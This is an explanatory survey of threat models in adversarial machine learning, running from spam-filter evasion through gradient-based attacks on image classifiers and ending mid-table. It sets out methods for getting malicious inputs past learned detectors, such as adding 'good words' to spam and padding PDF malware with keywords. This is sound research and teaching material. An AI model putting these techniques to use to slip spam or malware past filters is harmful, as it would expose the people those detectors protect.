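# Threat Models in Adversarial Machine Learning: Bounded Perturbations, Fixed Classifiers and Expert Attackers

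## What a threat model for a classifier states

Adversarial machine learning is the study of machine-learning systems that face someone who wants them to fail. The field is best known for adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has designed to make a model err. The attacker may be a spammer who rewords an advertisement until it gets through a filter, or a researcher who alters the pixels of a photograph until an image classifier mistakes a cat for a dog. A threat model states what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to do, and whether the attacker is assumed to act before or after the system's owner. Whether the system counts as secure depends on these assumptions. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) treat this dependence as part of what security means, and hold that security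 can be measured only against the goals and capabilities of some adversary.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It might sort emails into spam and legitimate mail, or pictures into cats, dogs and trucks. Its input is a list of numbers called features, such as word counts or pixel brightnesses. The function also contains adjustable numbers called parameters. Most classifiers compute a score or probability for each class and output the class with the highest value.

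Training sets the parameters. The designer collects examples with their correct labels and picks a loss function, which is zero for a perfect prediction and grows with the error. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, give the squared error, (f(x) − y)², as a common choice, where f(x) is the prediction and y the true label. The training algorithm then searches for parameters that make the total loss over the examples small. Afterwards the designer tests the model on separate examples, and the share it gets right is its clean accuracy. The parameters usually stay fixed from then on, except in online learners, which keep updating as new data arrive.

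The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change. Each slope tells how fast the loss would rise if that number went up slightly while the others stayed put. Training follows the slopes of the parameters downhill. An attacker can do the same calculation with the parameters held still and the input free to move, and go uphill. The arithmetic is easiest to see in a linear classifier, whose score is

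g(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

The slope of this score for feature xᵢ is the weight wᵢ. Suppose a network monitor flags traffic as an intrusion when g(x) is zero or more, with a weight of 3 on failed logins and −2 on ordinary page requests. Removing one failed login lowers the score by 3, and adding one page request lowers it by 2. An intruder who can see the weights can tell which edit lowers the score more. In a neural network, the attacker can use the slopes in the same way but has to recompute them after every step, because they differ from one input to the next.

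High accuracy on clean test data does not protect a classifier against adversarial inputs. As Papernot and colleagues explain, the standard procedure assumes that training data, test data and the inputs the model receives in use all come from the same probability distribution, and test accuracy estimates an average over that distribution. A model can therefore score very well while being badly wrong on inputs that almost never occur, and an attacker can submit exactly those inputs.

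### Evasion and poisoning

Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on learning systems along three axes, using a network intrusion detector as their running example. Influence separates causative attacks, which alter training through the training data, from exploratory attacks, which target the trained model without affecting training. Specificity is a spectrum from targeted attacks, where the attacker cares about one particular intrusion, to indiscriminate attacks, where any successful intrusion will do. Security violation separates integrity attacks, in which the detector classifies intrusions as normal, from availability attacks, which cause so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes useless. In a causative availability attack, for example, an attacker might corrupt the training data so that the detector rejects legitimate web connections and the administrator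 has to switch it off.

Researchers now mostly use other terms for the influence axis. *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's (2017) history of the subject, equates causative attacks with poisoning and exploratory attacks with evasion. The match is slightly inexact, because Barreno and colleagues' exploratory class also included attempts to learn about the model without fooling it. In the terminology of the US standards institute NIST (2025), poisoning happens at the training stage, while evasion modifies inputs to a model already in use. The spammer who rewords a message is evading the filter, but sending mail designed to end up in the filter's next training set would be poisoning.

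### Goal, knowledge and capability

Biggio and his co-workers described the attacker more than the attack. *Wild Patterns* and the three-part model in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) both build on the earlier taxonomy. The model assumes that an adversary acts rationally towards a goal, with some knowledge of the classifier and some capability to manipulate data. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) uses the same split, and distinguishes knowledge from capability by what attackers can observe and what they can alter.

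A threat model should specify which errors count as success for the attacker. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. This sense of "targeted" is unrelated to Barreno and colleagues' specificity axis, and Biggio and Roli avoid the clash by writing "error-specific" and "error-generic" instead. NIST's terminology keeps "targeted" and "untargeted" for evasion. The goal also includes how wrong the model should be. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, point out that an input that barely crosses the decision threshold would be enough, but the defender could undo it by moving the threshold slightly. Their attacker therefore looks for the input that the classifier misjudges with the most confidence.

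An attacker's knowledge ranges between two extremes. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and, in the fullest version, its training data and learning algorithm as well. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in a survey also titled *SoK*, order the levels in between by what an attacker can derive from each. An attacker with the parameters can compute the scores, and one with the scores can work out the label, but in general an attacker can't recover the parameters from the scores or the scores from the label. Attackers without the parameters can still gather similar data, train a surrogate model and attack that, hoping that inputs that fool the surrogate will also fool the original. Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone ever attacks with no knowledge at all. Someone trying to fool an animal classifier, for example, knows that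 it takes pixels as input and was trained on pictures of animals.

NIST treats the white-box case mainly as a way to test systems against a worst-case adversary, and regards black-box attacks as more practical.

In an evasion attack, the attacker's capability is the power to change inputs when the classifier is in use. NIST lists six capabilities across all attacks on predictive models, from control of training data to control of source code. An evasion attacker needs only the power to modify test inputs, plus query access in the black-box case. The threat model must also state how much the attacker may change an input. Biggio and colleagues set a maximum distance, d_max, between the altered input x and the original x⁰, and argue that the distance should reflect the attacker's effort or cost. For a spammer, d_max might be the number of words that can change before the message stops making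 sense.

The three parts combine into one optimisation problem: find the x that minimises g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max. Here g is the classifier's score for "malicious", or the surrogate's estimate of it if the attacker lacks the real one. Biggio and colleagues solve it by gradient descent, in an attack that NIST dates to 2013. The program computes the gradient at the current input and takes a small step that lowers the score. If the step goes beyond the permitted distance, the program moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region. It repeats this until the score hardly falls. The search can stall in parts of the input space that contain no real data, where the score is unreliable, so the attack has an optional term that pulls the search towards known legitimate samples.

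### Who moves first

A list of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities may not specify whether the attacker or the defender moves first. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes the order of moves an explicit part of the threat model, along with whether the game repeats.

If the attacker must commit to a method before seeing the defender's model, the method amounts to a fixed distribution of inputs. The defender can collect samples from it and train a new model that handles them better. If the defender commits first and the attacker then builds inputs from the model's parameters, no such fixed distribution exists, because a different model would have led to different attacks. A defence is reactive if it responds to attacks already seen, and proactive if it has to withstand future attacks. Email spam is a repeated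 game in which both sides keep adjusting, and researchers formalised a version of it in 2004. Most research on small perturbations assumes that the defender moves first and only once.

### What the attacker may submit

The action space is the set of inputs that an attacker is able and willing to submit. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five action spaces, according to whether the attacker must start from a given input and what must remain true of the result.

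- **Indistinguishable perturbation.** The attacker receives an input drawn from the data and may make only changes that no person could detect. A holiday snapshot whose pixels have shifted by an invisible amount would fit. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attacker would need this much stealth and found no compelling case.
- **Content-preserving perturbation.** The attacker again starts from a given input but may change it visibly, provided the content survives. Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen to get past a copyright detector. The viewers are on the pirate's side and will put up with it.
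- **Non-suspicious input.** Any input will do if it looks or sounds genuine to a person. An example is a television advertisement that seems innocent to the people in the room and makes their voice assistant buy something. The constraint matters only if someone is listening and the assistant does not confirm the order aloud.
- **Content-constrained input.** The attacker can build the input from scratch, but it has to carry a payload. A spam email must still advertise the product, and a malicious program must still run.
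- **Unconstrained input.** Anything goes. A thief with a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition can hold whatever he likes in front of the camera.

Physical limits, such as having to make the mask held up to the phone, are separate and can apply in several of these cases. Only the two kinds of perturbation have a starting point in the full sense, an original input that the attacker alters. Fenaux and Kerschbaum call an adversarial example made from a benign sample "grounded". They find that researchers long focused on the two perturbation settings and have only recently begun to study non-suspicious and content-constrained inputs.

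### Measuring a change

"No person could detect it" is hard to compute, and researchers on images have mostly used a norm in its place. A norm assigns a single size to a change. Write δ for the list of differences between the altered input and the original. The three norms in common use are:

- ℓ0, the number of entries of δ that are not zero (strictly speaking not a norm, though everyone calls it one);
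- ℓ2, the ordinary straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²);
- ℓ∞, the largest single entry of δ, ignoring its sign.

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which gives 3,072 values, scaled here from 0 to 1. Computers usually store each value as one of 256 levels, so a change of 8/255 is a change of eight levels. If every value in the picture changes by that much, the ℓ2 distance is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Turning one black pixel white gives nearly the same ℓ2 distance, but the two changes have very different sizes under the other two norms.

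| Change to the picture | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One black pixel turns white | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

All inputs within a distance ε of the starting point form a norm ball, and ε is the perturbation budget. In ℓ∞ the ball is a cube, so each value may change by up to ε independently of the others. Biggio and Roli associate ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets with dense attacks, which change all the pixels slightly. They associate the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, with sparse attacks, which change a few pixels a lot. They also add a box constraint that keeps each value within its legal range. The box can forbid changes to certain pixels, such as those in the background behind an object, by allowing each one only its original value.

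None of these norms measures how different two pictures look to a person. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to the eye, but for most pictures it produces a large change in any of these norms.

### The standard game

Given a norm, the usual threat model can be stated in a few lines. Gilmer and colleagues inferred it from well over fifty papers on defences, many of which did not state their rules explicitly.

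1. The defender trains a classifier f.
2. Chance draws a starting point x and its true label y from the data distribution.
3. The attacker picks a change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖ is the size of δ in the chosen norm.
4. The attacker wins if f(x + δ) ≠ y or, in a targeted attack, if f(x + δ) equals the label chosen beforehand.

The true label stays y after the change. That makes sense only if ε is too small to turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and the values of ε in use have a history of their own in experiments on photographs. To choose δ, the attacker usually looks for the permitted change that makes the loss as large as possible:

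δ_adv = arg max L(x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The error rate under attack is the share of draws on which f(x + δ_adv) ≠ y, and robust accuracy is the remaining share. Suppose a classifier labels 940 of 1,000 unaltered test pictures correctly, and an attack finds changes that cause errors on 400 of those. Clean accuracy is then 94%, and robust accuracy is 54% against that attack. A better search might find changes that the first one missed, so the measurement can overstate robustness, and finding the exact worst case is computationally intractable in general. Biggio and Roli also recommend repeating the measurement at larger and larger budgets and plotting the results, because the model with the best clean accuracy may lose accuracy fastest as the budget grows.

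This game has three built-in assumptions. The change is bounded, so x + δ must stay within ε of a starting point that the attacker did not choose. The classifier is fixed, so f is the same function while the attacker studies it and when the altered input arrives. The attacker is an expert who has the parameters, or a good substitute for them, and the skill to solve an optimisation problem with them. Researchers can compare these assumptions with what attackers do in cases involving spam filters, road signs, malware detectors, phishing pages and language models.

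## Spam filters: the first evasion problem

By 2003, filters that learned from examples were common enough that spammers had begun writing messages to evade them. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, saw only two ways past such a filter: add more words typical of legitimate mail, or use fewer words typical of spam. Spammers were trying both. Computerworld's *Uh-oh*, a report from a conference at MIT, lists misspellings such as "V1agra", words written vertically in the code and reassembled on screen by an HTML table, and white text on a white background, which a filter would process but a reader would not see. The tricks were not working very well, and Graham's filtering rate was still above 99.7%. Meanwhile, data-mining researchers generally treated spam as a static text classification problem, as Fawcett (2004) pointed out in *"In vivo" spam filtering*.

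### Added words and the score

Many of these filters used naive Bayes. The filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and the word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the first rate to the second. A word that is twice as common in legitimate mail as in spam gets a weight of about −0.7. The method is "naive" because it treats the words of a message as independent of one another, which lets the filter add their weights. The filter is therefore a linear classifier, and it blocks a message if the total is above a threshold.

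Suppose a message scores 3.5 and the filter blocks everything above 2.0. The spammer wants to leave the sales pitch unchanged and can only add words. The three most useful words available have weights of −0.7, −0.6 and −0.5. Adding the first two lowers the score to 2.2, which is still too high. Adding all three lowers it to 1.7, and the message gets through.

To do this, the spammer has to know which words are good. Graham had argued in 2002 that spammers couldn't know, because the most innocent words in someone's mail are the names of friends and the vocabulary of their work, which differ between recipients. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) describes two attacks he had presented at MIT in 2004 against his own filter, POPFile. In the first, he added random words to a short spam, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second, he also put a web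 bug in each message, a remote image that notifies the sender when it loads. He then trained another filter on which words had been in the messages that got through. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam delivered. Few spammers would go to that trouble for one inbox, and the attack fails if the mail program doesn't load remote images.

The web was an easier source of words. In a mailing-list post, *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported that about 40% of the uncommon words appearing near his email address on the web were purely "ham", the filter writers' word for legitimate mail. This weakened Graham's objection, at least for people with a public presence online.

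Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, compared the effects of adding random dictionary words and common English words to spam. They made 1,000 versions of one short spam for each number of added words. With 100 common words, the filter SpamBayes classified 943 of the 1,000 as legitimate. With 100 random words, it classified none as legitimate and was unsure about most. A second filter, CRM114, made no such errors in either test. Graham-Cumming mentions that the SpamBayes result has been criticized because the test emails had very little header information, which most filters of this kind rely on heavily.

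### A game with costs on both sides

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a formal game between the filter's owner and the spammer. The owner gains from each correct decision and loses from each error, with a much larger loss for blocking a legitimate email than for letting a spam through. The spammer gains when a spam gets through but loses some of that gain with every change to it, because a heavily edited advertisement sells less. In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 for a delivered spam and lost 1 for each added word. The owner gained 1 for a correct decision, lost 1 for a missed spam, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for a blocked legitimate email.

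The spammer moves against an ordinary naive Bayes filter, knowing all its weights and assuming that its owner expects no attack. Call the distance between the message's score and the threshold the gap. It is 1.5 in the example above. If change i costs cᵢ and lowers the score by dᵢ, the spammer has to choose a set of changes that will

minimise Σ cᵢ, subject to Σ dᵢ ≥ gap.

Dalvi and colleagues call the resulting message the minimum cost camouflage. The spammer sends it if it costs less than a delivered spam is worth, and otherwise sends the original. In the example the camouflage costs 3, so a spammer who gains 20 from a delivered spam will use it, but one who gains 2 will not. When every word costs the same, the spammer can add the best words first. When costs differ, the problem is a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard to solve exactly. Dalvi and colleagues solve it approximately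 by rounding the scores to whole numbers and building up the answer one feature at a time.

The filter's owner now replies. For each incoming message x′, the new filter needs the probability that a spammer would send x′, given that spammers disguise their mail. This is

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x that the spammer would turn into x′.

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unaltered. In the example, the message with three added words scores only 1.7, but its sum also includes the probability of the original, which scored 3.5. That raises the estimated probability that the message is spam, possibly enough to block it. The correction can also lower the estimate. If a message scores just above the threshold and a spammer could easily have disguised it, a spammer would not have sent it in that form, so it is probably legitimate.

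Dalvi and colleagues tested this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. With the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the spams before any were altered. Once the simulated spammer could add words, the ordinary filter missed all 481. The adversary-aware filter missed 93, and its false positives fell from two to none. In a harder test, where the spammer replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

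These are large improvements, but the aware filter faced exactly the attack it had been built to counter. The spammer did not know the filter had changed and had no chance to respond. The defender moves last here, whereas the attacker moves last in the standard game of later research. The numbers therefore measure how well a filter can recover from an attack that its owner understands completely.

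Dalvi and colleagues stopped there rather than look, as game theorists normally would, for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. They state that one always exists if each possible change either carries a penalty of one or is impossible, but calculating it requires the exact probability of every possible message. The calculation is also intractable in general because there are so many possible filters. With only five words that can be present or absent, there are 32 possible messages and 2³², or over four billion, ways to divide them into spam and legitimate mail. Dalvi and colleagues also thought it highly unrealistic to assume, as an equilibrium strategy does, that the opponent plays optimally. Dritsoula et al. (2017) later found an efficient algorithm for computing all the equilibria of one adversarial classification game, in which the attacker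 weighs the benefit of attacking against the penalty for being detected.

Dalvi and colleagues simulated further rounds with a simplified spammer, who learned a new naive Bayes model of the filter each time. The two sides never reached a stable strategy. Good words turned up in so much spam that they stopped indicating legitimate email, so the spammer dropped them, and a round later they indicated legitimate email again. The filter's average payoff alternated between two values.

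### The cheapest message that gets through

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that a real spammer rarely has perfect knowledge of the filter. The spammer in their model has to learn about the filter by sending messages to a test account and observing which ones are blocked. Each message is a query, and the filter is a fixed classifier whose weights do not change between queries.

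The spammer has an ideal message xᵃ, the one with the best sales pitch, and any other message x costs

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The aim is to find the cheapest message that the filter accepts, starting from one blocked message and one accepted message. The number of queries may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. The spammer doesn't need to work out the whole filter, only enough of it to find a cheap way through.

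The cost function here is a weighted ℓ1 distance from the spammer's ideal message. A spammer could also write a completely new advertisement, but in this formulation every message counts as an edit of the ideal one, and smaller edits are better. Later research on images also measured distance from an original, but in the standard game the original is drawn at random, whereas Lowd and Meek's spammer chooses it.

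For linear classifiers with continuous features, Lowd and Meek proved that the attacker can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest possible cost, for any ε > 0. This ε is a margin of error, not the perturbation budget. The attacker first finds two inputs that differ in a single feature and fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Starting close to the threshold, the attacker then changes each of the other features in turn until the filter's classification flips. The size of the change needed gives that feature's weight relative to the first one. Because cost and score are both sums over the features, the lowest-cost attack changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

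The problem is harder when the filter records only whether each word is present or absent, because the attacker can't make fractional changes. Even determining whether a given word can ever affect the answer is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Lowd and Meek nevertheless proved that if all changes count equally, the attacker can find an accepted message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. Their algorithm starts from an accepted message and repeatedly tries to undo one change or replace two changes with one. It keeps an edit if the filter still accepts the message, and stops when no such edit remains.

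An example shows why this works. Suppose the algorithm stopped at seven changes when three different ones would have been enough, and let G be the drop in score that the spammer needs. Together the three lower the score by at least G, so the best of them lowers it by at least G/3. The algorithm couldn't undo any of the seven, so the weakest six together lower the score by less than G, and the weakest two by less than G/3. The algorithm could therefore have replaced those two with the best of the three, so it would not have stopped at seven. If the two sets overlap, a similar argument applies to the changes they don't share.

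Lowd and Meek tried the algorithm on filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, a linear method also known as logistic regression. The simulated spammer could add or remove about 23,000 dictionary words. The median disguise changed 23 words against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy, and no disguise required more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. However, the attack needed a median of 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. Restricting the spammer to lists of 1,000 words reduced the median number of queries to between 9,000 and 25,000. These figures exclude the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy in which the attack could not start because it failed to find two messages that differed in a single feature and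 fell on opposite sides of the threshold.

### Good words

Finding the best disguise for each message is a lot of work for a spammer with millions to send. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek looked instead for lists of good words that would work on many messages, and tested them on the same kinds of filter. They measured how many words it takes to get half of all currently blocked spam through.

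A passive attacker guesses the words without any feedback. Random dictionary words made spam easier to detect, because so much spam already contained them that they had become a sign of it. Common English words helped a little, but it usually took over 1,000 of them. The best guesses were words that appeared much more often in public collections of news or Usenet posts than in spam.

An active attacker can query the filter. The attacker starts with two messages that differ by one word, one barely blocked and the other barely accepted. The "first" version of the attack adds dictionary words to the blocked message one at a time and lists each word that gets it through as a good word. The "best" version also ranks the good words. It adds a spammy word along with each good one, and if the message still gets through, the good word outweighs the spammy one.

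| Attack | Words, naive Bayes | Queries | Words, maximum entropy | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best passive | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Active, first words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Active, best words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Whether 60,000 queries are worthwhile depends on how many inboxes the filter protects. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million emails delivered, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. The number of inboxes also matters for Graham's argument about personal vocabulary. Lowd and Meek's filters were global, trained on the mail of many users, so a single list could work against everyone.

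The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary mail and missed 31% fewer spams, but active attacks, which query the filter, needed far fewer words to beat it. Some words had very large negative weights in the filter, so a spammer who found them needed only a few. When Lowd and Meek retrained the filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, though it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

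The only effective defence they found was frequent retraining. Suppose the spammer in the earlier example uses the −0.7 word so often that retraining moves its weight to 0. The same message now scores 3.5 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 2.4, and the filter blocks it again. *Adversarial Learning* leaves open whether what a spammer learns about a filter today will be useful tomorrow. Its theorems do not cover a filter that changes between queries, because they assume it stays fixed while the spammer queries it.

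### Gradient descent on the score

A linear filter gives a word the same weight in every message, so an attacker can use one list of good words for all of them. No such list exists for most other classifiers, and the 2013 attack by Biggio and colleagues follows the gradient of the classifier's score instead. It also replaces the cost function that Lowd and Meek's attacker tries to minimise with a fixed limit on the change, d_max. With that limit, the attack meets all three assumptions of the standard game: a bounded change, a fixed classifier and an expert attacker.

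Biggio and colleagues first tested their attack on handwritten digits, in images of 28 × 28 pixels. The target was a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can, trained on 100 samples to tell 3s from 7s. Starting from a 3, the program changed the image by a total of 10 grey levels at each step, up to a limit of 5,000, which is enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white or to change every pixel by about six levels out of 255. The classifier soon labelled the image a 7, although it looked very little like one. When they added their term that pulls the search towards real examples of the target class, the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. They set the limit to control the attacker's strength and were not trying to make the change invisible.

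The second experiment was closer to a real security problem. Attackers often hide malicious code in PDF files, and some detectors look for it by counting the keywords that describe a file's internal objects. Removing an object can corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so Biggio and colleagues let the attacker only increase the counts. The limit on added keywords, d_max, ranged from 0 to 50. The experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, with each detector set to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of the harmless ones.

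Five to ten added keywords were almost always enough to get past the linear support vector machine. The attack mostly added the same keyword repeatedly until its count reached the maximum, then moved on to the next best, much as a spammer would with good words. Attackers who knew neither the detector's parameters nor its training data did nearly as well by training a surrogate on only 100 files labeled by the real detector.

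Neural networks seemed much more robust at first, largely because the search for attacks got stuck. Their scores were almost flat around most malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. With the extra term pulling it towards harmless files, the search could continue, and many more attacks succeeded.

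## Altered ImageNet photographs: how the perturbation limit became standard

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied what image classifiers learn, without an attacker in mind. They found inputs similar to those in Biggio and colleagues' attack on digits and PDF files from the same year. A tiny change to a photograph does not normally change what it shows, so they expected a network that recognises a photograph to recognise its near copies too, but it often didn't. Their paper introduced the term "adversarial examples" for the near copies that fooled the network.

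### The nearest mistake

The search starts from a correctly classified picture x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l. It looks for the smallest change r that makes the classifier f answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

This problem is hard to solve exactly when the classifier is a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) instead. The first term penalises large changes, and the second penalises any answer other than l. They used L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser, and searched for a value of the constant c at which the network labelled x + r as l. The resulting change is small but not guaranteed to be the smallest possible.

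They tried this on AlexNet, a classifier for the large photograph collection ImageNet, and on a network with about a billion parameters trained on images from YouTube. They also attacked several small classifiers for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The search succeeded on every picture they tried. AlexNet labelled all the altered photographs in their illustration as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 ImageNet pictures was 0.0065, less than two of the 256 brightness levels.

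Random noise did far less damage than adversarial changes. For one MNIST network with two hidden layers, adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 caused an error on every training image, while Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused none. Noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples lie in rare "pockets" that random sampling around a picture would almost never find.

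This experiment has no perturbation budget because it searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Lowd and Meek's spammer similarly looked for the least-altered message that would get past the filter.

### One step along the gradient

L-BFGS needs many gradient calculations for each picture, which made it too slow for producing adversarial examples in bulk. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described a method that needs only one gradient calculation per picture. It first fixes the size of the change, then looks for the change of that size that raises the loss most.

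Close to x, a first-order expansion treats the loss as if it rose or fell in a straight line:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ,

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss for input value i. An ℓ∞ budget limits each δᵢ separately, so each product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The best change is

δ = ε · sign(g),

and it raises the approximate loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). Suppose a picture had only three values, with slopes of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.01, and ε were 0.1. The attacker would change the values by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, and the loss would rise by about 0.071. The third value contributes almost nothing, but under ℓ∞ changing it costs nothing extra.

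This is the fast gradient sign method. The choice of norm determines the direction of the step. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, used an ℓ2 budget, under which the best step follows the gradient itself, so the values with the steepest slopes change most.

The best-known demonstration uses a photograph of a panda. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence. After one sign step, it labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The step used ε = 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's internal scale matches the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image can store.

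Goodfellow and colleagues also measured error rates over whole test sets. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A maxout network, a type of neural network built from piecewise-linear units, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes.

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of a method that treats the loss as linear as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Such a method would fail if networks were highly non-linear around each picture. Earlier speculation had blamed extreme non-linearity for the vulnerability.

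The argument starts with a linear score, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. If an ℓ∞ budget lets each input change by at most ε, the score can shift by up to εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, n, even though the budget stays the same.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. If each has a weight of size 0.01 and can change by up to ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314, the worst change shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.96. If each value instead changes by ε with a random sign, most of the contributions cancel, and the shift has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.017. If the original score is 0.5 above the threshold, the worst change pushes it below, while random signs would need to produce a shift of almost 29 standard deviations to do the same.

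The worst change and a typical random change alter every value by the same amount, but the worst has about 55 times the effect. That factor is √3,072, the square root of the number of input values. For a 224 × 224 colour picture, which has 150,528 values, it would be about 388.

This fits the weak effect of noise in the earlier experiments, as well as several other results. Szegedy and colleagues had fooled a linear MNIST classifier with changes of size 0.062, about the same as their neural networks needed. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit further along the sign direction, the class scores changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε, which would not happen if adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets. Training on random noise also gave almost no protection. A maxout network trained with ±ε added at random to each pixel still misclassified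 86.2% of adversarial digits.

They also tested a shallow radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs near particular points and is therefore very non-linear. It misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%. However, such networks generalise poorly, and the deeper ones that resisted the attack had high error on the training data.

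*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly. Many networks divide the input space into regions within which the output is exactly linear. The original picture and its adversarial version lay in different regions, and the sign direction crossed more boundaries than random directions did. According to the paper, this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption. That conclusion is too strong if the assumption only has to hold approximately, because a score's slope can change slightly at many boundaries while the score still rises steadily.

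In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found successful changes that pointed against the gradient at the starting point, even though a linear approximation predicts that such changes would lower the loss. Linearity explains why a small change can be enough, but it doesn't account for every change that works.

### Patterns that predict the label

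The linear argument takes the weights as given, so it doesn't explain why training produces weights that make a network vulnerable to such faint changes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the faint patterns really do predict the label, so a network trained only for accuracy learns to use them.

Their definitions are simplest with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature here is any function f that computes a number from the picture, scaled so that its average is zero. It is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every picture:

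E[ min y·f(x + δ) ] > 0, with the minimum over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this test. For example, every dog picture might contain a faint pattern that raises half the pixel values by 0.01 and lowers the other half by 0.01, while every cat picture contains the reverse. A classifier could use the pattern to tell dogs from cats perfectly. A person would not notice it, and an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02 could change the dog pattern into the cat pattern.

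To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier, then altered each training picture until the classifier assigned it to a new class, and relabelled the picture with that class. The ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10 was 0.5, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 2.3 levels out of 255. To a person, the pictures looked almost unchanged and their new labels looked wrong. They trained a new network on these relabelled pictures and tested it on the original test pictures with their correct labels.

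One version used random new labels. The other gave each class the label of the next class in the list, so dogs were labeled as frogs. Both versions were repeated on a simplified version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
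| Altered, with the next class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

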